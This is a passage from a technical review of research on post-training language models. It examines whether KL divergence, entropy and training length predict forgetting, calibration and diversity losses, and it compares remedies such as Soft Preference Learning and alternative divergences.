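Experiments more directly support the idea that on-policy data matters. Unlike supervised training, GRPO samples from the current model and pushes down the probability of wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these two differences separately on the chemistry task. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while a method that used both right and wrong answers from outside the model behaved like supervised training. Chen and colleagues found that removing the KL penalty made little difference to forgetting, except when they trained Llama models on IFEval. REINFORCE, an older method without GRPO's comparison between responses, learned less but also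 forgot little in most cases.

One result complicates the explanation. Chen and colleagues also sampled five responses per prompt from the initial model, kept the correct ones and used them for ordinary supervised training. This is rejection sampling from the reference, as in the lemma, but the models forgot a great deal. The cause is probably that a few saved responses represent the whole filtered distribution poorly. If a saved response has 200 tokens and the reference gives them an average log-probability of −0.25 nats, the whole response has a log-probability of −50. A policy that had memorised five such responses would have a KL divergence of about 48 nats from the reference, even though the reference generated all five. When Chen and colleagues drew new samples from the current model at the start of each pass over the data, two Qwen models forgot little or nothing and learned at least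 about as much.

Training on fresh samples from the model does not by itself prevent forgetting. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy self-distillation, in which a copy of the model is given extra information, such as feedback, and supplies a target for every token the model generates. They trained one model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. With GRPO, it finished above its starting scores in every category. With self-distillation and a fixed teacher, it learned mathematics and science faster, but its tool-use score ended at 10%, compared with 49% before any training. A correctness reward reweights answers the model already gives, whereas a teacher can pull every token towards a different distribution, even when the model wrote the text.

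### Does the law hold in other experiments?

Chen and colleagues measured forward KL on the new task for their two smallest models, using 100 examples from each test set. They report a correlation of 0.52 between this KL and the drop in performance on other tasks, which corresponds to an R² of 0.27 for a linear fit. GRPO had both the smallest KL and the smallest drop in all six combinations of model and task. Between the two supervised methods, though, KL predicted forgetting poorly. In four of the six comparisons, the method with the larger KL had the smaller drop, although in one of these the drops were almost equal.

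The scale of KL divergence also differed greatly between tasks. GRPO on Countdown moved the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model by 34.9 nats, and its other scores fell by 0.9 points on average. Supervised training on the initial model's own MMLU answers moved the same model by only 3.0 nats, but its other scores fell by 14.0 points. Response length may explain part of the difference in KL if the figures are totals over whole responses. Either way, a threshold for safe drift on one task may be useless on another, and combining tasks with such different scales can weaken a linear correlation even if KL predicts forgetting well within each task.

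Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) disagree most clearly, in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*. They trained instruction-tuned models on two sets of new documents, one of 5,000 invented news passages that contradict what the models had learned and one of 3,226 biomedical texts. They compared several versions of fine-tuning and correlated the KL per token on the training documents with the drops in performance on IFEval and on hard mathematics problems.

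| Model | Documents | IFEval | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Three of the four biomedical correlations are negative, meaning that more drift went with less forgetting. But each is calculated from only six models, as Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in size to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and none of these comes close. The results are compatible with no relation, a fairly strong positive one or a fairly strong negative one. They do show that the law is not strong enough to appear reliably in a handful of runs, which is often all a developer has when choosing among settings.

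Adding a KL penalty to fine-tuning is a more direct test, because the penalty is meant to reduce drift. In the same experiments, it gave mixed results. When the models were trained on the news passages, the penalty raised Qwen's IFEval score from 65.8% to 69.8% but lowered Llama's from 68.1% to 64.9%.

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on science questions, first with supervised training and then with reinforcement learning. The final model did better on earlier tasks than the supervised one, even though its KL divergence from the original model was larger, which would be expected to mean more forgetting. It also shared 68% of the attention heads that the original model used to answer chemistry questions, compared with 52% for the supervised model. The experiment covers only one model,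 and reinforcement learning started from the supervised version, so it may have restored older skills that supervised training had suppressed rather than erased.

### KL on new prompts and on old ones

The proposed law uses drift on the new task's prompts to predict performance on other prompts. Drift on the new task does not logically limit performance elsewhere, since a model could match the reference exactly on every chemistry question and still produce nonsense when asked for a translation.

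In ordinary training, the relation between the two depends on how strongly each task's outputs respond to the shared weights. For a small change δ in the weights, the KL on a set of prompts is approximately

KL ≈ ½ · δᵀFδ

where F, the Fisher information matrix for those prompts, describes how sensitive the model's outputs are to each weight. Different prompts have different matrices. Consider a model with two weights. On the new task, the sensitivities are 1 for the first weight and 0.01 for the second, and on the old task they are the other way round. Changing the first weight by 0.2 gives a KL of 0.02 nats on the new task and 0.0002 on the old one. Changing the second by 2 gives the same 0.02 on the new task, but 2 nats on the old one.

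KL on the new task can still predict forgetting well if training tends to change the weights in directions that affect the new and old tasks in a stable ratio. This may be why one curve fitted every run in the image experiment, where every run used the same new task and the same old task. The ratio could easily change with a different set of training documents or a different old skill. Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanistic explanation of why larger shifts on the new task disrupt older knowledge.

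Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that researchers should measure KL on the old tasks. They prove that, if rewards range from 0 to 1, the change in average reward on an old task cannot exceed √(KL/2), where KL is the forward KL over whole responses to that task's prompts. This is Pinsker's inequality again, now applied to the old task's prompts. The bound guarantees that a small drift on the old task causes little forgetting, but a large drift need not cause much, so the bound is compatible with the result of Rojas Nunez and colleagues. It is also uninformative once the KL reaches 2 nats, which averages only 0.004 nats per token over a 500-token answer.

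Luo and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning is as safe as the earlier results suggested. They trained models that handle images and text on five recent tasks in turn: medical questions, navigation, geometry, puzzles and financial charts. They chose unfamiliar tasks because older benchmarks may have appeared in pretraining and could be easier to retain. When trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the 4-billion-parameter model lost an average of 14 points of accuracy on the first four tasks between finishing each task and finishing the sequence. With supervised training, it lost 28 points. The paper's title is accurate in that reinforcement learning did cause forgetting, but in this comparison it caused about half as much as supervised training.

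They conclude that the usual KL penalty, which covers only the current task, does not reliably reduce forgetting and limits new learning. Their own results for the 4-billion-parameter model are more favorable. With the penalty, accuracy on the first four tasks fell by an average of 8 points instead of 14, while accuracy immediately after each task was only 0.7 points lower across all five. But the benefit was not consistent across model sizes. Keeping a model close on new prompts can thus reduce forgetting in some runs, as the law would predict, but does not guarantee a reduction in others.

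### Can mode-seeking training protect old skills?

Reinforcement learning can preserve old behaviour better than supervised training, even though the "mode-seeking" nature of reverse KL might suggest the opposite. Chen and colleagues used a simulation to show why. They represented the ideal outcome as two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Supervised training drew its samples only from the new curve, while reinforcement learning drew them from the model.

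When the model was a single bell curve, it had to give up one peak to cover the other. It forgot slightly less with forward KL: by the time it had largely learned the new task, its overlap with the old curve had fallen by 0.64, compared with 0.70 for reverse KL. When the model had two bell curves, it forgot less with reverse KL. Forward KL lowered the overlap by 0.12 because it took probability from the old curve to cover the new data. Reverse KL moved the second curve to its target and left the first largely unchanged, because samples near the old peak already matched the target and so had little effect on the model. This advantage shrank as the new target moved further from the model's second curve, and the model then began to forget with reverse KL too.

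Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, formalized this picture in theorems and separated two kinds of loss. In mass forgetting, the model still contains the old behaviour but gives it no probability. In old-component drift, the old behaviour itself changes. Mass forgetting is like losing access to knowledge that a better prompt might still reach, while old-component drift is closer to erasing it.

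Their argument is simplest when old and new behaviour never overlap. Let w be the probability that the model gives to old behaviour and a the share it should have. Forward KL on new data alone is then

log(1 / (1 − w)) + KL(new data || model's new component)

The first term increases with w, so training pushes w to zero, however well the model represents the old behaviour. Reverse KL towards the full target contains the term

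w · log(w / a) + (1 − w) · log((1 − w) / (1 − a))

which is smallest at w = a, so the model keeps the right share. When the two behaviours are overlapping bell curves of the same shape, reverse KL can disturb an old component that is already correct only through samples that could belong to either curve. If the target gives both curves equal weight, the chance that the target assigns an old sample to the new curve is at most 30% when the peaks are two standard deviations apart, and 0.6% when they are six apart.

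The comparison favours reverse KL because its target includes the old behaviour and the supervised data does not. Whether the old behaviour survives at the optimum depends on whether the target contains it, not on the direction of the KL. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that if old examples make up 20% of the supervised data, the forward-KL optimum also keeps 20% of its probability on old behaviour. If the reverse-KL target contained only new behaviour, and old and new behaviour did not overlap, any remaining old behaviour would make the divergence infinite, so the best model would drop it completely.

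This limits what the theory can explain about real training. A KL penalty puts the reference model's behaviour into the target, but Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty in their language-model runs, and the models still forgot little. The two-curve model also leaves out the prompt. A language model has a separate distribution of responses for each prompt, so learning to answer chemistry questions doesn't have to take probability away from translations. Mass forgetting better describes a model that has started to answer every prompt as if it were the new task, as the Llama model trained on Countdown may have done.

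### Which skills are most fragile?

Skills that a model gained in post-training were the most easily lost in the document experiments. Padmanabhan and colleagues compared scores before post-training, after it, and after further fine-tuning on the news passages. These are the scores for Qwen2.5 7B, in percent.

| Benchmark | Pretrained | Post-trained | After the news passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (format instructions) | 57.2 | 80.7 | 65.8 |
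| MATH-Hard (mathematics) | 27.4 | 49.9 | 24.5 |
| HumanEval (code) | 56.1 | 78.7 | 69.5 |
| Big-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 49.5 | 53.7 | 52.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 42.1 | 42.9 | 38.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1 | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| MuSR (multistep reasoning) | 38.1 | 39.8 | 40.7 |

Post-training had raised the scores in the first three rows by more than 20 points each, and these scores fell the most. Across the seven benchmarks, the correlation between the gain from post-training and the later loss was 0.83 for this model, 0.94 for the 3-billion-parameter version, 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.56 for Qwen3 8B. These correlations are somewhat inflated because the gain and the loss are both calculated from the same post-trained score, so an error in that score moves them together. GPQA also had little room to fall, since guessing among its four options gives 25%. Neither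 problem can explain why the first three scores fell by 9 to 25 points while Big-Bench Hard fell by 1.4.

Padmanabhan and colleagues interpret the pattern as a return towards the pretrained model. The results for Qwen3 8B partly support this. Post-training had lowered its Big-Bench Hard score from 56.5% to 47.4%, and training on the news passages raised it to 53.9%. But its MMLU-Pro score, which post-training had also lowered, fell further. The mathematics score in the table also ended below the pretrained level. Fine-tuning seems to undo some of post-training, but it also causes other damage.

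Models can also lose older skills. InstructGPT lost skill at reading comprehension and translation, which it had learned in pretraining. Luo and colleagues report that GRPO training on the five image tasks lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's average on 11 outside benchmarks from 59.5% to 53.1%. Its score on questions about real-world photographs fell from 68% to 48%, while its score on a test of visual mathematics rose from 57% to 65%. The five tasks centred on reasoning, and training on them apparently strengthened related skills at the expense of others.

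Similarity to the new task doesn't always protect a skill. Wang and colleagues measured how far each benchmark's text lay from the training data. With self-distillation, the largest losses were on moderately similar tasks, while very similar and very different tasks mostly improved. They suggest that moderately similar tasks are close enough for training to change the model's answers but not close enough to benefit. The starting model scored 62.9% on GPQA, and every self-distilled version they list scored lower, whether it was trained on mathematics, science, tool use or code. The versions trained on mathematics scored 55.9% and 58.7%, while the model trained with GRPO on the same data scored 62.8%.

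## Do the losses follow a predictable curve in KL or training length?

Researchers have fitted smooth curves to some of these losses and used them to predict the losses in later or larger runs of the same kind. The curves change with the data, the training method and the learning rate, so KL or step count alone doesn't determine how much a model loses. The best-tested curves describe forgetting in supervised fine-tuning.

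### Entropy and accuracy

The best-known curve for RLVR links entropy to accuracy, with no KL in it. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics or code, with β = 0. As training lowered entropy, accuracy rose along

R = −a · exp(H) + b

where R is accuracy on validation problems and H is the average entropy per token on the training prompts. The coefficients a and b are fitted constants. Two of them were enough to fit more than 200 measurements.

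Accuracy reaches the curve's maximum, b − a, when entropy falls to zero. The coefficient a determines how much accuracy rises for a given fall in entropy. If a = 0.3 and b = 0.8, accuracy is 31% at 0.5 nats per token, 43% at 0.2 and 50% at zero. A straight line between the end points would give 42% at 0.2 nats, so the data would have to be very precise to show that the curve is exponential rather than linear over this range.

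On Qwen2.5-7B, three training algorithms gave the same fitted curve. But its coefficients depended on the training data, and within the Qwen2.5 family they changed steadily with the logarithm of model size. Cui and colleagues suggest using small models to estimate the coefficients for larger ones.

They also fitted the curve to the first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 runs, about 15% of training, and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points on mathematics and 1.2 on code. These errors are small, but those first steps probably already covered most of the curve. Averaged over the 11 models, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first twelfth of training. The formula also needs entropy as an input, so it can predict a model's accuracy at 0.1 nats but not the step at which the model will get there.

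Cui and colleagues describe performance as "traded" for entropy, but they limit the law to runs without an entropy bonus or KL penalty, and they don't consider it universal. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* reports training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting value of about 0.37 nats per token. Accuracy kept rising, and the final model averaged 45.4% on five mathematics benchmarks with an entropy of 0.31, while an ordinary run reached 45.0% with an entropy of 0.018. The law therefore describes ordinary training, but a model can reach that accuracy without losing as much entropy.

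Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE-RL*, held entropy at several levels and found that accuracy was highest at an intermediate one, whereas Cui and colleagues' curve would put the highest accuracy at zero entropy. The method controls entropy by training on a few extra correct answers, sampled at a higher or lower temperature, which could also affect accuracy in other ways. But a comparison of existing methods in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) also found no consistent advantage for low or high entropy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training and still scored 71.0% on MATH500 with a 7-billion-parameter model. The best method scored 77.2%, and the ranking of methods did not follow their entropy.

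One reason may be that average entropy combines changes with different effects. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) divides RLVR into a rising stage and a plateau. In the rising stage, falling entropy in wrong answers coincides with rapid gains. On the plateau, learning depends more on particular high-entropy tokens, including those near the end of a response.

### Entropy and diversity over training steps

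Entropy per token would be a convenient substitute for output diversity if the two moved together. *Revisiting Entropy* compared them in four training runs that differed only in the weight of an entropy term, which was negative in one run to make entropy collapse faster. It measured diversity in answers to competition problems by multiplying the shares of distinct n-grams for n from 1 to 5. The rank correlation between entropy and this measure during training averaged 0.88.

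That association is strong, but any two quantities that fall throughout a run have a rank correlation of 1, even if they are unrelated. The run with the largest entropy bonus is more informative, because entropy rose in its later stages and n-gram diversity followed a similar path. But a rank correlation doesn't give a formula for converting entropy into diversity, and n-grams measure wording rather than meaning.

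The typical curve against training steps is steep at first and then nearly flat. In Cui and colleagues' runs of 2,400 gradient steps, the average model had undergone 73% of its total entropy loss by step 200 and 94% by step 800. Simple exponential decay at the rate of the first 200 steps would have reached 99.5% by step 800. The slower tail could come from the training itself or from averaging 11 models that lose entropy at different rates.

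Combining results from different studies predicts the curve poorly. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL grew with the square of the number of steps, and in theory entropy changes in proportion to √KL for small drifts. Together, these imply that entropy falls linearly with steps, so about 8% of the loss would occur in the first twelfth of training, not the observed 73%. The square-root rule applies only near the reference, and Gao and colleagues used a learned reward model, so either result may not hold in RLVR.

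Final entropy can also vary between runs that make the same number of passes over the data. In *Revisiting Entropy*, it was 0.118 with one update per batch of responses, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four, while average accuracy differed by less than a point. The upper clipping threshold limits how far training can raise a token's probability within one batch. With four updates, raising this threshold from 0.20 to 0.28 made entropy rise during training and end at 0.54. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that clipping affected how entropy changed even when rewards were random and the model had nothing to learn from them.

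A smooth curve also does not predict sudden failures. Cui and colleagues proposed Clip-Cov to slow the fall in entropy by limiting updates on the tokens that would reduce it most. In one 7-billion-parameter run in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Clip-Cov scored 60.8% on MATH500 at step 3,600 and 0.2% at step 4,000. Responses had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, reports a Clip-Cov run that did well early but whose response length later collapsed. In other Clip-Cov runs, low entropy was productive, and the account recommends reading entropy alongside validation scores.

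### Forgetting in supervised fine-tuning

The most precise fitted curves are for forgetting, and all of them come from training on fixed text. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Kalajdzievski (2024) trained Llama 2 7B chat for 260 steps on either OpenOrca, a dataset of instructions with answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, or news articles published after the model's training. The runs used LoRA with different numbers of added weights.

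Forgetting here means the fine-tuned model's average loss, on Wikipedia text, in predicting what the original model would have predicted next. It rose almost linearly as the loss on the new data fell. Each 0.1-nat drop in that loss came with 0.17 nats more forgetting when the new data was OpenOrca and 0.11 when it was the news. The linear fits explained 95% and 97% of the variance, respectively.

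A second formula gives forgetting in terms of the number of trained weights P and steps N:

F = F_max − c · [(p₀/P)^u + (n₀/N)^v]^w

The other symbols are fitted constants, and F_max is the limit as both P and N grow. For the smallest adapters on OpenOrca, with about 20 million trained weights, the published constants imply that each doubling of training adds less forgetting than the one before. The implied rise is 0.09 nats between steps 50 and 100 and 0.06 nats between steps 100 and 200.

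Kalajdzievski then tried both formulas on methods outside the original fit, including full fine-tuning and much larger adapters. The formula in weights and steps still explained 87% of the variance, but the straight line explained only 19%. Some methods, such as training only the top three layers, caused more forgetting than the line predicted. The loss on new data therefore nearly determines forgetting within one method, but not across methods.

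This measure is also closer to drift than to lost ability. After 200 steps on OpenOrca, the model's accuracy on a set of hard science questions had fallen only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but it gave the original model's answer only 67.2% of the time. Newly correct answers had nearly offset newly wrong ones. The two datasets also damaged different skills, so a curve for total forgetting wouldn't show which ones a model is about to lose. Training on the news lowered accuracy on the science questions more, while training on OpenOrca removed more refusals. The original model refused 32 of 50 harmful requests, the news-trained version 24 and the OpenOrca version 16.

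Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured the rise in loss on pretraining text. They ran 1,500 fine-tuning runs on 12 kinds of text, using models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters and datasets of 300,000 to 30 million tokens. Their law is

loss after = loss before + A · D^s / ((1 + B·p) · N)^t + E

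where D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, N is now the number of parameters, and p is the share of pretraining text mixed into the training data. The remaining symbols are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. More new data increases forgetting, while a larger model or more pretraining text reduces it. The exponent s ranges from 0.10 for Wikipedia to 0.48 for books, so ten times as much data multiplies the middle term by 1.3 in one case and 3.0 in the other.

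The law extrapolated well to larger models and datasets. Bethune and colleagues fitted it to models with up to 334 million parameters and datasets of up to 3 million tokens, then predicted the loss for models two to four times as large on datasets three to ten times as large. The average error was 0.83%.

That percentage is a share of the total loss, not of the increase. For a 334-million-parameter model fine-tuned on 3 million tokens of code without pretraining text, the published constants give an increase of about 0.12 nats per token. If the total loss were 3 nats, an error of 0.83% would be 0.025 nats, or a fifth of the increase. A version of the law that left out the loss before fine-tuning still had an error of only 1.05% on the full set of runs, compared with 0.49% for the chosen version.

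Bethune and colleagues took each measurement at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss on the new text, which came later for larger datasets. The law therefore doesn't describe how loss changes with the number of training steps. Loss on pretraining text increased throughout fine-tuning, so stopping earlier or later would have changed the result.

Both laws come from training models to predict the next token in fixed text, so neither covers reinforcement learning, which usually causes less forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues' quadratic curve in KL covers both kinds of training, but they fitted it to accuracy rather than loss, and it matched the results for language models much less closely than those from their image experiment.

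### Calibration

Most of the evidence on calibration shows which way it changes but doesn't establish a curve. In Wang, Jiang and colleagues' DPO experiments, calibration error rose with training steps, and rose less at larger β, but only for confidence about human preferences. *Revisiting Entropy* also tracked confidence in its four runs, and the runs whose entropy collapsed further were more overconfident, without exception.

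Part of that match follows from the definitions. Confidence was the average log-probability per token of the model's own responses. Averaged over all sampled tokens, that is entropy with the sign reversed, so confidence must rise when entropy falls. The more informative finding is that the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers narrowed, so confidence became a worse guide to correctness.

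*Revisiting Entropy* is one of the few papers to measure two losses in the same runs, but it compares them with training steps and entropy, not with KL. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) proposes a mechanism for the rise in confidence. In the two models Tomihari examined, the vectors that represent different texts tend to point in similar directions, with average cosines of 0.61 and 0.66, so rewarding a token in one context also tends to raise its probability in others. The similarity varied much more in one model than in the other, so the mechanism gives little reason to expect the same rate of change in both.

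In theory, ECE should grow roughly in proportion to √KL along the ideal path, which suggests a curve to test. In the earlier example, where answer A is right for 70% of the questions and the reference is perfectly calibrated, ECE divided by √KL is 0.63 at β = 1 and 0.50 with no penalty. A reference that is already overconfident would start with a nonzero ECE, and an underconfident one would become better calibrated at first. In RLVR, accuracy can also rise faster than confidence, which lowers ECE as KL grows.

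The table compares the fits. "Outside the fit" means data that the researchers did not use to estimate the constants.

| Source | Relation | Fitted range | Result outside the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Accuracy falls with exp(entropy) | RLVR, 0.5 to 32 billion parameters | Error of about 1 point on later steps of the same runs |
| Kalajdzievski | Forgetting is linear in new-task loss | One 7-billion-parameter model, 260 steps | 19% of variance across other methods |
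| Kalajdzievski | Forgetting is a power law in trained weights and steps | Same runs | 87% of variance across other methods |
| Bethune and colleagues | Forgetting is a power law in data and model size | 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters | 0.83% of total loss on larger models and datasets |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Forgetting is quadratic in forward KL | Image networks and a 3-billion-parameter model | Weak or mixed correlations in later work by others |

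### Why one curve does not fit every run

Losses are easy to plot against training steps, but step counts are hard to compare between runs. Halving the learning rate roughly doubles the number of steps needed to move a model the same distance. Cui and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, while the rate in *Revisiting Entropy* peaked at twice that and then declined. Step 200 is therefore not equivalent in the two studies, even though both collected 4,096 responses at a time.

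The work done in a step also varies. Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *RETOOLSQL*, trained a 31-billion-parameter model to write database queries. At each step they generated responses to 12 times as many questions as the update could use, and kept only the questions that drew both right and wrong answers. They also lowered the KL coefficient from 0.005 to 0.001 and then to zero during training, a schedule meant to preserve entropy early on. A curve fitted to the early steps would therefore describe losses under a different objective from the one used at the end.

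KL avoids some of these problems, but its direction matters. Reverse KL barely changes as a good answer goes from rare to almost absent, so on a plot against reverse KL, most of that decline would fall within a narrow strip at the right.

Response length can also change how much entropy a model appears to lose, because the entropy of a whole response is the sum over its tokens. If training lengthens responses from 500 to 2,000 tokens while average entropy falls from 0.4 to 0.1 nats per token, entropy per token drops by three-quarters but the total stays at 200 nats. Neither measure shows whether the extra tokens contain different ideas or just more ways to phrase the same one.

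The composition of the training data changes the curve even when the amount of data is fixed. *Revisiting Entropy* built smaller datasets either at random or from a few clusters of similar problems. The clustered data led to lower final entropy in four of five comparisons. With only 616 clustered problems, entropy ended at 0.024, compared with 0.118 for the full set of about 17,000. Average accuracy was slightly higher with the small set, but the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 74% to 70%.

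The prompts on which KL is measured matter just as much, since a given amount of drift on a new task can accompany very different amounts of drift on old ones. Whether the training data is on-policy or fixed may also matter. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, one reinforcement learning run moved much further in KL than a supervised run on fixed answers but forgot far less, although the two runs also used different tasks.

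Diversity can also recover during a later stage, as it did in Olmo 3's second round of supervised training. If that stage moved the model further from the base, then diversity doesn't always fall as total KL rises. If it moved the model back towards the base, the order of stages matters less than it seems. Without KL measurements, the data fit either explanation.

### How to test a curve in KL

A convincing test would start every run from the same checkpoint and vary the task, the learning rate, β, and whether the data is on-policy or fixed. Each combination would need about five random seeds, because runs with identical settings can end at quite different KL values.

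Researchers would then save checkpoints at chosen values of KL instead of at fixed steps. Values such as 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3 nats per response would cover the early region, where theory predicts the fastest change. Researchers would also save a checkpoint whenever a run reached a reward target, such as 50%, 60% or 70% accuracy. If KL determines the losses, they should be similar in runs with the same KL, even when rewards differ, and should vary among runs that have the same reward but different KL.

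At each checkpoint, the measurements should include:

- KL in both directions, per token and per response, on the training prompts and on a fixed set of prompts from older tasks;
- diversity of meaning among correct answers to the same prompt;
- a smooth measure of calibration error, along with AUROC;
- accuracy on older tasks, both at the first attempt and over many attempts.

Detecting the losses requires large benchmarks. With 500 questions and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, so a drop of 2 points would be hard to distinguish from sampling noise. Halving the standard error takes 2,000 questions.

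The most important step is to hold out whole recipes, because checkpoints from one run resemble each other and predicting its later ones is a fairly easy test. Suppose researchers train 60 models on three tasks and save ten checkpoints from each. They have 600 data points but only three tasks on which to check whether the curve transfers. They should fit it on two tasks, predict every checkpoint on the third, and repeat until each task has been held out. They should also choose the formula beforehand, because a line, a square root and an exponential can look alike over a short range.

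Researchers should then compare the KL curve with simpler predictors, such as the number of steps, the gain in reward or the average loss across all runs. If the curve's errors on the held-out task are about as small as the differences between random seeds, a developer could reasonably use KL to forecast losses in a new run. If the gain in reward predicts the losses equally well, measuring KL adds little. If the curve fits each task separately but predicts the held-out one poorly, developers would have to refit it for every new task.

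## Which losses can be avoided without weaker optimisation?

After training, developers can repair much of the damage to calibration, often with little loss of accuracy. Replaying old answers during training can prevent much of the forgetting and some loss of diversity. Other methods increase diversity but reduce reward, and some may do no better than training less.

A loss that a developer can easily repair shouldn't count in full against stronger optimisation. Suppose stronger optimisation raises accuracy by 5 points but also raises ECE from 0.05 to 0.20. If an afternoon's work brings ECE back down to 0.07, the accuracy gain should be weighed against the remaining 0.02 increase in ECE and the afternoon's work, rather than the original 0.15 increase.

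A remedy also has to beat raising β or stopping training earlier, which gives up some reward but should reduce the losses. The useful comparison is therefore between a model trained with the remedy and one with the same reward that was trained with a higher β or stopped earlier.

### Weighting entropy separately

Soft Preference Learning (SPL), which Slocum and colleagues propose, splits the KL penalty into its two parts and gives each its own weight:

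maximise E[r] + α · H(π) − β · cross-entropy(π, π_ref)

The optimum is proportional to π_ref^(β/α) · exp(r/α). Setting α = β gives the standard objective. Using a larger α is equivalent to taking the standard optimum, raising the probability of each whole response to the power β/α, and renormalising, so Slocum and colleagues treat α/β as a "global temperature".

In the 80/20 example, with an even reference and β = 0.1, the majority's choice gets 99.9999% of the probability at a global temperature of 1, 99.9% at 2, 94% at 5 and 80% at 10. Raising β to 1 in the standard objective would also give 80%, but it would preserve the reference's probability ratios between equally rewarded responses, whereas SPL shrinks them. At a global temperature of 10, a response that is a thousand times less likely than another with equal reward under the reference becomes only half as likely. This helps if the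 reference is too narrow, but it is risky if the reference gave low probability to bad text that the reward model fails to penalise.

Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on general preference data, separately with DPO and SPL, then tested each version with up to 128 attempts per mathematics problem. The table shows the share of GSM8K problems each version solved at least once, with problems grouped by how many attempts a similar model needed.

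| Problems and attempts | DPO | DPO, sampling temperature 1.1 | SPL, global temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 1 attempt | 34.2% | 26.4% | 24.3% |
| Medium, 1 attempt | 9.0% | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| Medium, 128 attempts | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% |
| Hard, 1 attempt | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Hard, 128 attempts | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% |

SPL gained nearly 10 points on hard problems with 128 attempts but lost 10 on easy problems with one attempt. Raising the sampling temperature slightly, which needs no retraining, achieved more than half of that gain. The test used 200 problems per dataset, so SPL's remaining 4-point advantage could be noise.

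For any single problem, the setting that works best for one attempt also works best for 128, because the chance of at least one success always rises with the chance of success per attempt. Diversity helps at 128 attempts because the score is an average over problems. If the chance of solving a hard problem rises from 1% to 2% per attempt, the chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts rises from 72% to 92%. An easy problem whose chance per attempt falls from 34% to 24% is still almost certain to be solved.

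### Why sampling temperature is only a partial substitute

Raising the sampling temperature flattens each next-token distribution. For a single-token choice, such as a lettered answer, this has the same effect as a global temperature. In longer text, it also raises the probability of tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens. Suppose that at each position one suitable token has 99.9% of the probability and 50,000 unsuitable ones share the rest equally. A temperature of 1.2 raises the unsuitable tokens' combined share from 0.1% to 1.9%, and the chance that a 100-token response contains none of them falls from 90% to 15%. In the GSM8K experiment, DPO at a temperature of 1.2 solved only 22% of the hard problems in 128 attempts.

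SPL models stayed coherent at much higher global temperatures, although quality declined. Slocum and colleagues point out that a global temperature preserves the ranking of whole responses, while a token-level one can reverse it. This doesn't fully explain the result, because the two kinds of temperature would produce identical text in the example above, where each token's probability is independent of the earlier ones. A likelier reason is that SPL trains on pairs of real responses, which contain few nonsense tokens, so nothing in training raises their probability.

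If so, a sampler that removes unlikely tokens should close much of the gap, and it does. Min-p sampling discards any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. With min-p applied to both methods, DPO did better on the hard GSM8K problems, and SPL did better on the hard problems in MATH, a more difficult set. In general chat, the methods were compared on nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure. SPL had a better trade-off than DPO with plain temperature on all nine, but beat all the sampling methods on only six.

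### Other divergences in preference training

In DPO experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, Wang and colleagues found that replacing reverse KL with another divergence can also increase diversity. Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence treats the two distributions symmetrically, and α-divergences form a family between reverse KL (α = 0) and forward KL (α = 1). This α is unrelated to the α in SPL.

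| Divergence | Alignment accuracy | Entropy | Share of distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.8% | 12.85 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.4% | 12.98 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.210 |

Accuracy here is the share of pairs in which the model favours the response that people preferred, so guessing would score 50%. Forward KL's gain over guessing was a quarter of reverse KL's. All six accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test on 256 pairs with a standard error of about 3 points. The gap between reverse KL and JS would then be a single pair.

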